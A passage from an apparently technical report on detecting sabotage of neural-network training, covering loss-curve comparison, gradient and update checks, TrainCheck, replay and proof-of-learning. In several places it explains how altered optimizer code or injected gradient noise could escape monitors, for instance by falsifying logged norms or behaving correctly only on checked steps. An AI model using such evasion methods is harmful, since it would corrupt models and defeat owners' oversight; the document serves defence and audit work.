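Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, applied this to language models of 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters. For the curves to match, the models need the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter and the same value of

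τ = 1/(ηλT)

where η is the peak learning rate and λ the weight decay. A saboteur who halved every AdamW update from the start, including the weight decay, would in effect halve η and double τ. By Bergsma and colleagues' results, the loss would then fall more early in the run and less later. Nobody has tested whether this would reveal deliberate sabotage.

The method helped diagnose an accidental fault in a training run with 1.8 billion parameters. The smoothed training loss rose visibly only after 90 per cent of training, but comparison with the rescaled curve of a 500-million-parameter model showed that the run had begun to go wrong at about 60 per cent. Because of the earlier date, the team suspected a restart on a different allocation of machines and did not search for repetitive data late in the run. The cause was a numerical fault in the code that computed the loss, which appeared only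 when the machines processed certain numbers of examples at once. After fixing it, the team restarted from before the divergence, and the new curve followed the reference closely.

This is the best published evidence that an expected curve can expose a delayed problem well before the raw loss does. But it comes from a single accidental fault, not one designed to be hard to see.

The final loss is unknown during a run, so Bergsma and colleagues divided the loss by the number that best aligned the curve between 25 and 50 per cent of training with the smaller model's curve. If sabotage raised the loss by the same factor throughout the run, this division would cancel out the increase. Interference that starts after the aligned stretch is easier to see because it changes the curve's shape. A scaling-law forecast can detect a uniform rise, so the two methods work best together.

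A mismatch can also be harmless. In the runs by Bergsma and colleagues that were longest relative to model size, the larger models' training loss fell further than expected near the end, while their loss on held-out text followed its projection. Someone looking only at the training loss would have overestimated how much these models had improved.

### Can the owner trust the logged loss?

All these comparisons assume that the recorded loss is genuine. But a program produces that loss, and someone who can alter the optimizer can often alter that program too. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the model code is malicious, the reported loss may not reflect every gradient that changes the model.

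The owner should therefore compute a validation loss independently. A separate program can load each checkpoint on another machine and measure its loss on text that the training job has never had access to. This program needs its own trusted copies of the libraries and the model code, because a compromised model file could contain the same altered code. It can also measure the loss on the job's own validation text. If that result differs from the logged loss, the owner should find out why, whatever the curve looks like. Differences in numerical precision or text processing could innocently cause a mismatch, so the owner should first compare the two programs on a checkpoint known to be sound.

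The validation text has to be large enough to detect the differences being measured. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 2.5, the average over a million independent tokens has a standard error of 0.0025, which is more than the seed variation in Altenbernd and colleagues' 10,000-step runs. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so the real error is larger. Using the same text for every checkpoint and reference run cancels most of this error, because a difficult passage raises the loss for all of them.

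An average loss can still hide damage to the model's performance on a small part of the data. When Rahaman and colleagues relabelled one of 40 clusters of training images, accuracy on the other images hardly changed. If the clusters are equal in size and the error rate on one rises from 5 to 100 per cent, the overall error rate rises by only 2.4 percentage points. Measuring validation loss separately for each language, subject or type of image makes such damage easier to find, although each smaller sample gives a noisier estimate.

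## Monitoring gradients, updates and parameters

The loss curve shows the combined effect of many updates, so damage can build up before it becomes visible. Measurements from a single training step can give earlier and more specific evidence. A program can log the length of the gradient, measure how far the parameters moved, and compare that movement with the update calculated from the optimizer's formula.

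### What to measure

Most training programs already log the gradient norm ‖g‖, because gradient clipping uses it. Multiplying the gradient by ten makes the norm ten times larger. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of the d entries raises the norm to about √(‖g‖² + dσ²). Flipping the signs of some or all entries leaves the norm unchanged.

To see what happened to the parameters, the owner can compare the size of the update with the size of the parameters:

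r = ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖ / ‖θₜ₋₁‖

AdamW moves each weight by about 0.23 times the learning rate when successive gradients are unrelated. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and weights of typical size 0.02, the ratio of update size to weight size, r, is about 0.35 per cent. It is best to calculate r separately for each layer, because a layer that has stopped learning has an r of zero even if the rest of the model is changing normally.

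The ratio r falls as the schedule lowers the learning rate. It can also return to normal during an attack, because weight decay slowly shrinks the weights when someone suppresses the gradient-based term. A companion measurement removes both effects:

u = ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖ / (η√d)

Here u is the typical movement per parameter in units of the learning rate η. Under AdamW it normally lies between about 0.23, when successive gradients are unrelated, and 1, when they are constant. η must come from the owner's planned schedule, because if a saboteur lowers the rate inside the optimizer and the monitor uses that lowered rate, u will look normal.

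The cosine similarity between the update and the downhill direction shows whether the parameters moved the right way:

cosine = −g · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁) / (‖g‖ ‖θₜ − θₜ₋₁‖)

For plain SGD, the cosine similarity between the update and the negative gradient is exactly 1. Momentum mixes in older gradients, so the normal value is lower. If batch errors dominate and successive gradients are unrelated, it is √(1 − β₁²), or 0.44 at β₁ = 0.9. Adam's division by √v also changes the update's direction, so the owner has to measure the normal range on clean runs.

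Adam's stored averages obey strict limits that the owner can check without knowing the gradient. The average of squared gradients, v, can't fall by more than a factor of β₂ in one step, because the squared gradient added to it is never negative. At β₂ = 0.999, a drop of more than 0.1 per cent is therefore an error. The size of a step also has a limit. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gradient-based part of a step can never exceed

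η (1 − β₁) / √((1 − β₂)(1 − β₁²/β₂))

for any parameter, whatever the gradients were. With β₁ = 0.9, this is 7.3 times the learning rate at β₂ = 0.999 and only 1.16 times at β₂ = 0.95. Suppose someone multiplies every finished update by ten, and the normal updates follow a bell curve with a spread of 0.23η. At β₂ = 0.999, about one parameter in 650 would break the limit, which is millions of parameters in a large model.

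In many distributed runs, several machines hold copies of the same parameters, called replicas, which should stay identical. To check this, each machine can compute a hash, a short code that changes if any parameter changes, and exchange only the hash. If the hashes differ, the replicas no longer match. This check would expose code that reverses updates on one machine in a hundred, as ByteDance employees alleged, but not code that makes the same change on every machine. It also can't be used where a run divides the parameters among machines without copying them.

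### Comparing the update with the formula

The strongest check predicts the update and subtracts it from the real one. The checker takes the parameters and optimizer state from before the step, a gradient it trusts, and the planned learning rate and weight decay. It applies the optimizer's formula to get the predicted change Δ* and compares it with the actual change Δ:

R = ‖Δ − Δ*‖ / ‖Δ*‖

If the optimizer did what it should, R is zero apart from rounding error. The table shows how R and two of the simpler measurements change when someone alters the finished update under SGD with momentum of 0.9. Batch errors dominate the gradient in this example.

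| Change to the finished update | Update size (normal = 1) | Cosine with the gradient | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.9 |
| Reversed | 1 | −0.44 | 2 |
| Replaced by a random vector of equal length | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Noise of equal length added | 1.4 | 0.31 | 1 |

The gradient norm at that step is normal in every row. Only R responds to all four changes, and its expected value does not depend on the model or the stage of training.

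A checker that predicts a parameter's change from its gradient can miss sabotage if the gradient has already been altered. Suppose that, late in training, an AdamW parameter has θ = 0.02, m = 0.00002, v = 10⁻⁸ and a new gradient g = 0.00005, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and λ = 0.1. The formula predicts a change of −0.0000696. If the optimizer adds the gradient-based step instead of subtracting it, the change is +0.0000684, and the fault is obvious. If someone reverses the gradient before it reaches the optimizer, the change is −0.0000396, because momentum from earlier steps still carries the parameter downwards. A checker with the true gradient finds a discrepancy of 43 per cent, but one that reads the reversed gradient also predicts −0.0000396 and detects no fault.

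Checking the optimizer's arithmetic is therefore easier than checking the gradient. Any machine can repeat the arithmetic, and the check can use a very small error tolerance. With 32-bit numbers, rounding at θ = 0.02 causes an error of at most about 1/75,000 of this update. The check needs the full-precision copy of the parameters, because in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, neighbouring numbers near 0.02 are 0.00012 apart, which is more than the whole update.

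A gradient recomputed independently will differ slightly from the original because of rounding inside the model. *TTrace* (2025), which compares distributed training programs with a reference implementation, reports that rounding errors in low-precision formats are large enough to be hard to distinguish from errors caused by bugs. The owner should first measure how much two trusted machines normally disagree, then set the tolerance for R above that level.

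For a model with 7 billion parameters, storing the old parameters, m, v and the gradient for the check takes 112 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers. After clipping has scaled all the gradients by a common factor, AdamW treats each parameter separately, so the checker can use a random sample. A sample of 10,000 parameters takes only 160 kilobytes. If someone alters one parameter in a thousand, a sample of that size misses every altered parameter about once in 22,000 checks. Sampling single parameters does not work with Muon, because its formula acts on whole matrices.

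### Where the norm comes from

The program averages and clips the gradient between the backward pass and the optimizer. A logged norm describes the gradient only at the stage where the program measures it, so code that adds noise after that stage does not change the norm logged for that step.

The interference may still show up in the log indirectly, because the noise pushes the parameters away from the minimum and the gradient grows as they move away. Suppose the loss is again ½θ², the learning rate is 0.001, the ordinary batch noise has standard deviation 1, and the injected noise is 50 times as large. A gradient norm measured after the injection jumps about fiftyfold at once, but one measured before the injection rises by only about 50 per cent and takes over a thousand steps to do so. This slower rise is even smaller in directions where the loss is flatter.

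Measuring the parameter change avoids this problem because the measurement comes after every stage. The owner can also log the gradient norm twice, once after the backward pass and once just before the optimizer. Clipping and averaging should account for the whole difference between the two values.

### The gradient norm in *(A)iSpy*

Rahaman and colleagues' late gradient noise should be easy to see in a norm logged after the injection. Their noise has a standard deviation of σ = αφ√Var(g), where α sets the strength and φ is 1 minus the current norm as a fraction of its peak. The passage that introduces the formula doesn't say what the variance is taken over. If it is the variance across the d entries of the gradient, whose mean is close to zero, then √Var(g) is about ‖g‖/√d. The noise vector has length σ√d, so

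length of noise ≈ αφ‖g‖

and the norm of the altered gradient is about √(1 + α²φ²) times the true norm. At activation the norm is below a fraction τ of its peak, so φ is at least 1 − τ. Rahaman and colleagues list τ and α for every pair of model and dataset except VGG-16 on ImageNet, which used a different trigger. Their settings give the following minimum jumps. The last column assumes a norm just under the threshold.

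| Dataset | Model | τ | α | Rise in the norm at activation | New norm relative to the earlier peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 0.55 | 50 | 23-fold | 12 times |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 100 | 45-fold | 25 times |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 0.90 | 100 | 10-fold | 9 times |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.85 | 100 | 15-fold | 13 times |
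| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 50 | 13-fold | 9 times |

A simple alarm that triggers when any norm reaches several times its earlier peak would detect all of these cases. The norm would also stay high until training ends, unlike in an ordinary spike.

If the variance in the formula is instead taken across batches, the noise is αφ times as long as the ordinary batch error. Batch error makes up most of the gradient near a minimum, so the jump is almost the same. Even if batch error accounted for only half of the squared norm, the rise would be 32-fold instead of 45-fold.

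The noise levels in the paper provide a check that doesn't depend on how the variance is defined. Rahaman and colleagues report that σ ranged from 0.001 to 0.03, which they describe as two to three orders of magnitude below typical gradient magnitudes early in training. But σ applies to each parameter separately. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so the whole noise vector has a norm of about 3,300σ, or between 3.3 and 100. If "gradient magnitudes" means the norm of the whole gradient, the noise was about 3 to 33 times as large as an early gradient, which agrees well with the last column of the table.

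The researchers evidently expected the noise to raise the norm, because their code freezes the recorded peak when the attack activates. This prevents later norms, inflated by the noise, from cancelling the attack.

They tested a runtime monitor that used timing and summaries of each layer's activations, which are the layer's outputs. It did no better than chance, scoring 0.492 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because the monitor didn't use gradients, this result is little evidence of how well a monitor based on gradient norms would work. Their evidence that the sabotage evades standard diagnostics is that training remained numerically stable and the loss did not diverge.

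An owner who logs the norm too early could monitor the parameter change instead. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the noise makes the first altered update about 10 times its normal length if successive batch gradients are unrelated, and momentum raises this to about 21 times within ten steps. The schedule had cut the learning rate tenfold two epochs earlier, which partly hides the jump in raw update size, but dividing the update by the learning rate, as in u, makes the jump clear.

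### The BLOOM-176B fault

Accidental faults show what these measurements can detect in a real training run. In 2022, the team training BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, used an optimizer from the DeepSpeed library with a mistake in its gradient clipping. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs what happened.

The run used 384 GPUs for three and a half months. It split most layers across several GPUs but gave each GPU a full copy of the small normalisation layers, which hold less than 1 per cent of the weights. For these copied layers, the optimizer clipped the gradient only on the first GPU. The copies therefore received different updates, and their weights slowly diverged.

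The loss and accuracy looked normal, and the developers only noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating a different error. Accounts of the repair differ. The paper gives 12 days for diagnosis and repair in one place and nine days for merging the copies and limiting the damage in another. The conference slides by Jiang and colleagues give four days for diagnosis and repair.

The damage appears when the team merges the copies into one model. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault in a small language model, where merging the copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7 per cent after 2,000 steps and by 4.7 per cent after 4,000. Comparing the copies would have exposed the fault almost at once. In the reproduction, clipping first took effect in the second step, and the comparison found a mismatch in the third. The comparison detects a difference as small as 10⁻⁸ in a single value,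 which is far too small to see in a loss curve.

### TrainCheck

Jiang and colleagues found the mismatch with TrainCheck, a tool that infers rules, called training invariants, from healthy training programs and checks whether a new run obeys them. One invariant is that copied weights must stay equal across GPUs, and another is that a call to the optimizer must change the model's parameters. TrainCheck also infers when each invariant applies, since weights that the program splits across GPUs are supposed to differ.

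The rules can be learned from small runs. All the rules in the evaluation came from runs with at most four GPUs and 100 steps, and a two-GPU run was enough for the rule that exposed the BLOOM fault. Working out the rules took up to 38 hours, but this happens before training begins.

The main test used 20 real faults that had caused no error message. TrainCheck detected 18, each within one step of the fault's first effect. Alarms for spikes, stalled progress and statistical outliers in the loss, accuracy and gradient norm together detected two. Both were in models that had stopped learning entirely, and detection took four epochs. A checker for array shapes detected one.

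This comparison probably overstates TrainCheck's advantage a little. The simple alarms used the same settings for all 20 faults, and an owner who knew the normal gradient norm of a particular run could set a much tighter limit. Many of the faults were also unrelated to gradient size. One, for example, made a data processor return only the first item of each batch.

Jiang and colleagues measured false alarms on 63 tutorial programs with no known faults. The false alarm rate was below 2 per cent when the rules were learned from five or six programs, and below 5 per cent when they were learned from two or three. A person may still have to sort through many alarms. Checking a model that had stopped learning against rules from a single, quite different program turned up 100 violations, 52 of which pointed to the real fault. The user had given the optimizer an outdated set of parameters, so it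 never changed the ones in use.

Checking 100 rules usually slowed training by less than 2 per cent. The largest slowdown was 1.6-fold, in a very small model with very short training steps. Tracing every Python call with the built-in tracing tool would have slowed training 200- to 550-fold.

TrainCheck should detect skipped updates, or an optimizer that behaves differently on one machine. It would be less suited to detecting sabotage that alters the size or direction of updates, because it records only hashes of arrays, to save storage and time. A hash can show that the parameters changed, but not how far or in which direction. If every machine halves or reverses its updates, or adds the same noise to them, the parameters still change and the machines' copies still agree. Jiang and colleagues accept that hashes rule out fine numerical analysis. TrainCheck also cannot monitor what happens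 inside code written in lower-level languages, and it interferes with PyTorch's compiler.

In *TFCheck*, Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019) turned a catalogue of common training problems into automatic tests that check programs written with the TensorFlow library while they run. *Testing Feedforward Neural Networks Training Programs* (2022) presented a more complete debugging tool based on the same principle. In their conference talk *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang (2026) still described current practice as relying on coarse, noisy signals that teams sample only periodically.

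### Frozen weights on Apple hardware

A bug in PyTorch shows why the owner should measure each layer separately. In a 2025 blog post, elanapearl traced a stalled training run to PyTorch's code for Apple GPUs. Two operations failed without an error message when writing to an array whose values were not stored next to one another in memory. Adam uses one to update v and the other to apply the step to the parameters.

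The affected model's encoder weights had that unusual memory layout because the program had created them by transposing the decoder's weights. Adam's stored averages inherited the layout, so the encoder's weights stayed frozen while training continued. The fault affected PyTorch versions before 2.4.

A gradient norm would give little warning of this fault, because the backward pass still computes a gradient for the frozen weights. The size of the whole update is not much more useful, since freezing one half of a model reduces it by only 29 per cent if both halves normally move equally far. The encoder's own r, however, would have been exactly zero from the first step, and the predicted-update check would have given R = 1 for every encoder weight.

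The fault was also in code below the level of Adam's formula, so someone reading the optimizer's Python file would have found nothing wrong. They would miss sabotage in a low-level library for the same reason.

### Silent hardware corruption

Silent data corruption produces wrong gradients even when the code is correct. The largest error on Ma and colleagues' faulty machines was 5.1 per cent of the gradient norm. An error of that size changes the norm by at most 5.1 per cent, and by only 0.13 per cent if it is perpendicular to the gradient. Ordinary variation between batches would hide either change.

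Comparing individual values may reveal far more than comparing norms, because a norm dilutes a few bad values among millions of good ones. Ma and colleagues found that some values inside the model's calculations were wrong by large factors, although such mismatches were generally rare. A value-by-value comparison requires a training run that gives identical results on healthy machines. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* describes tests of this kind, which ran deterministic training jobs on known-faulty servers from a cloud provider.

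The size of the immediate disturbance is also a poor guide to the eventual damage. *TrainSDC* (2026) recorded both the largest change in the loss and the change that remained at the end of training. Faults in the query and key calculations, which determine how much attention a language model gives to each earlier word, did more lasting damage than faults in other parts of the same layers, whose effect on the loss was larger but shorter. An alarm that ranks faults by the height of the loss spike would therefore rank the less damaging ones higher.

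*TrainSDC* sorts existing defences by method: checking overall training signals for corruption, verifying selected calculations, searching for faulty devices, or running the work twice. Its own protection kept results close to those of a fault-free run when faults were sparse, and prevented divergence when they were frequent enough to ruin an unprotected run.

Hardware faults are harder to tell from sabotage when they are intermittent. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) studies permanent GPU defects that cause errors only intermittently. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) lists hung jobs, unstable performance and training that deviates from its expected course among failures with no clear signal. Former ByteDance employees blamed sabotage for similar symptoms, so the symptoms alone cannot identify the cause. Hardware is the more likely explanation if the mismatch stays with one machine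 after a clean installation of the software, whereas a mismatch that also appears when the same software runs on healthy machines suggests a problem in the code.

### Small biases and moving thresholds

A small bias that never changes direction is hard to see in any single step. Suppose the gradient has norm 1 and consists mostly of random error from batch sampling, and someone adds a fixed vector of length 0.05 to it at every step. If the two are perpendicular, the norm rises by about 0.1 per cent, and the cosine similarity between the altered and unaltered gradients is still 0.999. After 10,000 steps of plain SGD at a constant learning rate, the bias has moved the parameters by 500 step-lengths, while the random errors have moved them by about 100 because they partly cancel.

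The predicted-update check does better, because R is 0.05 at every step if the checker has the true gradient. Where rounding differences are of a similar size, the checker can average the difference vector Δ − Δ* over many steps. Averaging over 100 steps shrinks independent rounding errors to a tenth of their size but leaves a constant bias unchanged. Some rounding methods also produce a bias, so the owner should run the same test on a clean installation before drawing conclusions.

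A fixed limit on the gradient norm is hard to set because the normal value changes during training. It can shift when the learning rate falls, and in Rahaman and colleagues' VGG-16 runs on ImageNet it rose throughout. A limit that suits the first week may be far too loose or too strict in the last. Comparing each norm with a recent average only partly solves this, because the average will also follow a slow, harmful change. Clean runs of smaller models with the same schedule give a more stable reference, provided the owner compares norms at the same fraction of training.

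Runs without sabotage also have spikes, so one extreme value is weak evidence. Isolated spikes have little effect on the median norm over 100 steps, which rises only if about half of the steps are affected. It would rise within about 50 steps of the start of Rahaman and colleagues' continuous noise.

### Monitors inside the compromised program

Altered code can falsify these measurements just as it can falsify a logged loss. In the ByteDance case, the alleged clipping file would have falsified the gradient norm. TrainCheck has the same weakness because it works by replacing functions in the running program with its own versions, and a malicious package can do that too. Jiang and colleagues designed it to find mistakes, not to resist an attacker. TrainCheck could also learn the wrong rules if the example programs ran on the same altered library.

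Rahaman and colleagues suggest moving some of the monitoring outside the runtime. A trusted layer could limit which arrays each extension may change and record what the extension does. They warn that useful extensions perform many of the same operations as harmful ones, so the layer would need different rules for different extensions. They also propose comparing a machine's energy use and data traffic with those of a trusted reference, but expect that small changes to arrays already in memory may leave no usable signal.

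Saved parameters are harder to fake than a log, because they are the product the owner wants. The training program can save its full state before and after a step, and a separate machine with its own copy of the optimizer can check the change. If the saved parameters pass and training continues from those files, that step did no harm through the optimizer's arithmetic. The owner has to choose the steps at random and keep the choice secret until each step is over, because altered code could otherwise behave correctly only on the steps due to be checked. If the code reverses a quarter of all updates, 20 such checks have about a 0.3 per cent chance of missing every reversal.

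The separate machine still needs a reliable gradient. If it takes the gradient from the training program, it can only confirm that the optimizer handled that gradient correctly, so it would miss noise added before the optimizer, as in *(A)iSpy*. To catch that noise, the machine has to recompute the gradient from the original batch.

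## Recomputing training steps and restoring a damaged run

Replay means recomputing part of a training run from a checkpoint to see whether the result matches the recorded one. Because replay recomputes the gradients from the original examples, it can expose altered gradients as well as altered updates.

### What to save and compare

An owner can repeat a training step only after saving everything that determined it:

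- the parameters and, for AdamW, the averages m and v and the step count t
- the identity of the examples in the batch, with a hash of their contents so that nobody can replace them later
- the state of the random number generators, which decide, for example, how the program crops each image
- the learning rate and other settings, taken from the owner's plan and not from the program's log

A separate machine with its own trusted software loads this state, computes the gradient on the same batch, applies the optimizer and compares the result with the next saved state. The comparison should include m and v, because a falsified v changes the size of many later updates, and each of those updates would pass a replay that started from the falsified state.

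For a model with 7 billion parameters, θ, m and v take up 84 gigabytes in 32-bit numbers, so few owners could keep every step. Nguyen and colleagues divide a run into segments of 50 steps. The trainer saves the full state at the start of each segment, the batch identities and the parameters at the end. After each epoch the trainer publishes a single hash that depends on all these files, and only then does a random draw decide which segments to check. The trainer can delete the others, which in their estimate cuts storage 5- to 17-fold. They measure the mismatch as

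e = ‖θ̂ − θ_end‖ / ‖θ̂ − θ_start‖

where θ_start and θ_end are the recorded parameters and θ̂ is the recomputed result. In an unaltered segment, e contains only rounding differences. If every update had a tenth of its proper length, e would be about 0.9, and if every update were reversed it would be about 2.

The replay must not use the training program's own libraries, because code that reverses the update at step 5,000 will normally do so again, and the two results will match. Running the replay on another machine does not help if that machine has a copy of the same software. An independent optimizer also has to follow the original's conventions, since two correct implementations of AdamW that scale weight decay differently will produce different results.

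Replay reuses the recorded batches, so it would not detect the hostile data orders of Shumailov and colleagues, in which every gradient is correct for its batch. To catch those, the owner has to regenerate the order from the random seed with trusted code. The owner also has to redraw the initial weights this way to catch the rearranged weights that Grosse and colleagues described. The test of starting weights in *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) would miss them because it checks whether each layer's values follow the claimed distribution, but not whether they are in the right positions.

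### Why honest results differ, and how to set a tolerance

Computers round after every floating-point addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. A GPU splits large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU types split them differently. Delays in fetching numbers from memory can also change the order.

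These differences are tiny in one step and grow over a run. Jia and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, then repeated the training with the same starting weights and batches. After one replayed step, the gap between the two results was 0.001 of the distance between two independently trained models. After the complete run of 78,000 steps, that fraction was about 0.96. Settings that force repeatable operations reduced it only to 0.57, slowed training and lowered accuracy by over one percentage point. Replay therefore works on short stretches between checkpoints.

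Nguyen and colleagues set the tolerance at ten times the largest error in replays of the verifier's own honest run. For their image classifier, whose GPU operations were not exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. With a tolerance of 0.84, the test would still reject reversed updates, but it would accept a segment in which every update was a fifth of its correct length.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that a constant tolerance is also too loose when the honest updates are small. They propose accepting a step only if the difference between the recorded and recomputed updates is shorter than both updates. This rule stopped every forgery they knew of. Geometrically, it also keeps the angle between the two updates below 60 degrees, but an update 60 degrees off loses three-quarters of its guaranteed progress.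 Detecting sabotage therefore requires a limit of a few per cent of the update's length, rather than 100 per cent.

An owner may be able to avoid the problem by replaying on the same type of GPU. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) repeatedly obtained identical results on one type, but three types produced three different models from the same seed and software version. If training repeats exactly, any difference between the original run and the replay needs an explanation.

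### How many steps to check

Suppose that a fraction p of the steps is altered and the owner replays k steps chosen at random. If every altered step exceeds the tolerance, the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If interference occurs in the last 13 per cent of a run, p = 0.13. Twenty checks then have about a 94 per cent chance of detecting it, and 33 checks have about a 99 per cent chance. In a run of 100,000 steps, replaying 33 of them adds 0.03 per cent to the computation.

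The cost rises steeply as interference becomes rarer. The table assumes that the owner never draws the same step twice.

| Altered steps in 100,000 | Checks for 99% detection | Share of the run recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13,000 | about 33 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | about 460 | 0.5% |
| 100 | about 4,500 | 4.5% |
| 10 | about 37,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 99,000 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works well against sustained interference but is likely to miss a single altered step. Such a step seldom does much harm if it is of normal size, though, and measuring update sizes should reveal a very large one.

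Spreading the checks over the run improves the odds of catching a delayed attack. If the owner divides the run into eight equal parts and replays one random step from each, the last check falls in the final 12.5 per cent. The eight checks are then certain to catch an attack that alters every step in the last 13 per cent of the run. The choice of steps has to stay secret until the run has ended. Otherwise, sabotaging code could wait until the checked step in a part had passed, then alter the rest of that part without being detected.

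Replaying stretches of 50 steps saves storage when the altered steps are scattered. If one step in a thousand is altered, about 5 per cent of the stretches contain one, and replaying 92 stretches gives a 99 per cent chance of detection. This takes about as much computation as replaying 4,600 single steps, but the owner needs far fewer saved states. However, the other steps in a stretch dilute the effect of an altered one. One reversed step among 50 unrelated ones gives an e of only about 0.28, which would pass a loose tolerance.

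The test can miss altered steps or flag unaltered ones. If only half of the altered steps exceed the tolerance, 20 checks at p = 0.13 have a 74 per cent chance of detecting the interference, instead of 94 per cent. If 1 per cent of unaltered steps fail, 20 checks of a clean run have an 18 per cent chance of giving at least one false alarm, so the owner should repeat a failed check on another trusted machine before acting on it.

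Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with experiments. Checking ten random segments caught every run with flipped gradient signs, because all the segments in those runs were altered. They also tested runs in which the trainer had skipped the last tenth of training and invented the record of it. The formula predicts that at most 35 per cent of these runs should escape detection, and between 31 and 49 per cent did. For the image classifier, 22 of 45 runs escaped, 21 of them because no invented segment was drawn. In the other run, one drawn segment was partly invented, but 70 per cent of it was genuine, and its error of 0.58 was below that run's tolerance of 0.65. If only one segment had been altered, the chance of drawing it would have been just 1.5 to 12 per cent.

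### Proof-of-learning

Researchers developed replay mainly for cases where one party trains a model for another. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed hashing the intermediate states and letting the verifying party choose which stretches of training to recompute. Jia and colleagues later turned the idea into proof-of-learning, a log of checkpoints, batch identities and settings that a trainer can use to show they did the work. They also meant it to settle disputes over who owns a stolen model.

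To save computation, their verifier replays only the largest updates in each epoch, because they expect a forged log to contain unusually large jumps. This rule is bad for finding optimizer sabotage, since shrunken updates would almost never be among the largest and reversed updates have the normal size. Fang and colleagues show that the rule also fails against forgers, who can influence which updates the verifier selects. They conclude that a provably robust version requires a better theory of how training noise behaves.

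These attacks let someone who holds a finished model fabricate a training history for it using little compute. An owner checking their own run has no reason to do that, so the attacks matter most when a contractor supplies the log. The lessons about tolerances and sampling apply whoever supplies it.

### Repeating the run elsewhere

Optimistic verification accepts a result unless someone challenges it. In the scheme of Srivastava and colleagues, a challenge requires an auditor to repeat the whole run. To make the results match exactly across GPU types, both sides calculate in 64-bit numbers and round to 32 bits after each layer. Occasionally the two machines would still round a value differently, so the trainer logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With GPT-2, a small language model, the log took about 18 to 20 megabytes per step, or around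 2 terabytes for 100,000 steps, although the auditor needed only a couple of dozen entries per step. The auditor also has to see the data and the weights, which many companies would refuse to share.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several providers run the same job and a referee is called in if their results differ. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and recomputes only that. The researchers' software fixes the order of additions so that repeating a computation gives identical results. Most of the researchers work for Gensyn, which develops a network for decentralised training, so they have an interest in the method.

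Both schemes are designed to reach a correct verdict if one auditor or provider is honest. But if every provider has installed the same compromised library, even honest providers will return the same damaged model and no dispute will arise, so at least one of them needs software from a separate source. Neither project had extended exact replication to training spread over many GPUs, which is how companies train large models, so replay with a tolerance remains more practical there.

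### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince others that a stated computation took place without revealing the data or the model. Checking the proof takes seconds or less, but producing it takes far longer because the trainer has to translate every intermediate value into a special arithmetic and account for it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports proving times for low-rank fine-tuning, which changes only a small add-on to the model. For a model of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At the same ratio, proving a 30-day run on the hardware that trained it would take about 82 years.

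Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say in *zkLLMPoT* that proving every backward pass of a large language model is impractical with current methods. Their system instead proves that a finished model reaches a certain loss on text that an auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. The computation required does not depend on the length of the run. The proof leaves out the optimizer, so although it could stop a trainer from lying about the loss, it could not show that the loss would have been lower without interference.

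Even a proof of every training step would show only that the run matched its written specification. If engineers derived that specification from an altered optimizer, the sabotaged run would pass verification.

| Method | Reported cost | Largest model trained in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random replay (Nguyen and colleagues) | Under 1.5 seconds for ten segments; 1.5–2.3 full trainings including the verifier's own reference run | 500,000 parameters |
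| Proof-of-learning (Jia and colleagues) | Replay of the selected stretches, plus checkpoint storage | ResNet-50, about 23 million |
| Full audit (Srivastava and colleagues) | Time multiplied by 1.2–1.4 for the trainer and 1.3–1.7 for the auditor | 117 million |
| Several providers and a referee (Arun and colleagues) | At least two runs, each taking about 1.7 times as long for a 1-billion-parameter model on a suitable GPU | 1 billion (8 billion for fine-tuning) |
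| Cryptographic proof of a fine-tuning step (Xia and colleagues) | About 1,000 times the step | 13 billion |

An owner who suspects their own software can learn the most per unit of computation by replaying randomly chosen training steps on a trusted installation. The other methods are mainly useful when the owner has to convince somebody else or check somebody else's claims.

### Keeping altered code out

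To prevent sabotage, a team first needs to know exactly which code is running. It can pin every package, which means recording the version and hash so that the installer refuses anything else. Pinning would have blocked the fake torchtriton package for anyone who had recorded the genuine package's hash, but users of daily test builds usually want the newest version rather than a pinned one. If a package is already compromised when a team pins it, the team will keep installing the bad version, so someone has to review the code first.

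Reproducible builds go further than a digital signature, which only identifies the publisher. Several parties compile the same source code independently, and if their files are identical, nobody added anything during compilation. But Rahaman and colleagues note that a signed, reproducibly built extension can still read gradients and change weights with ordinary operations.

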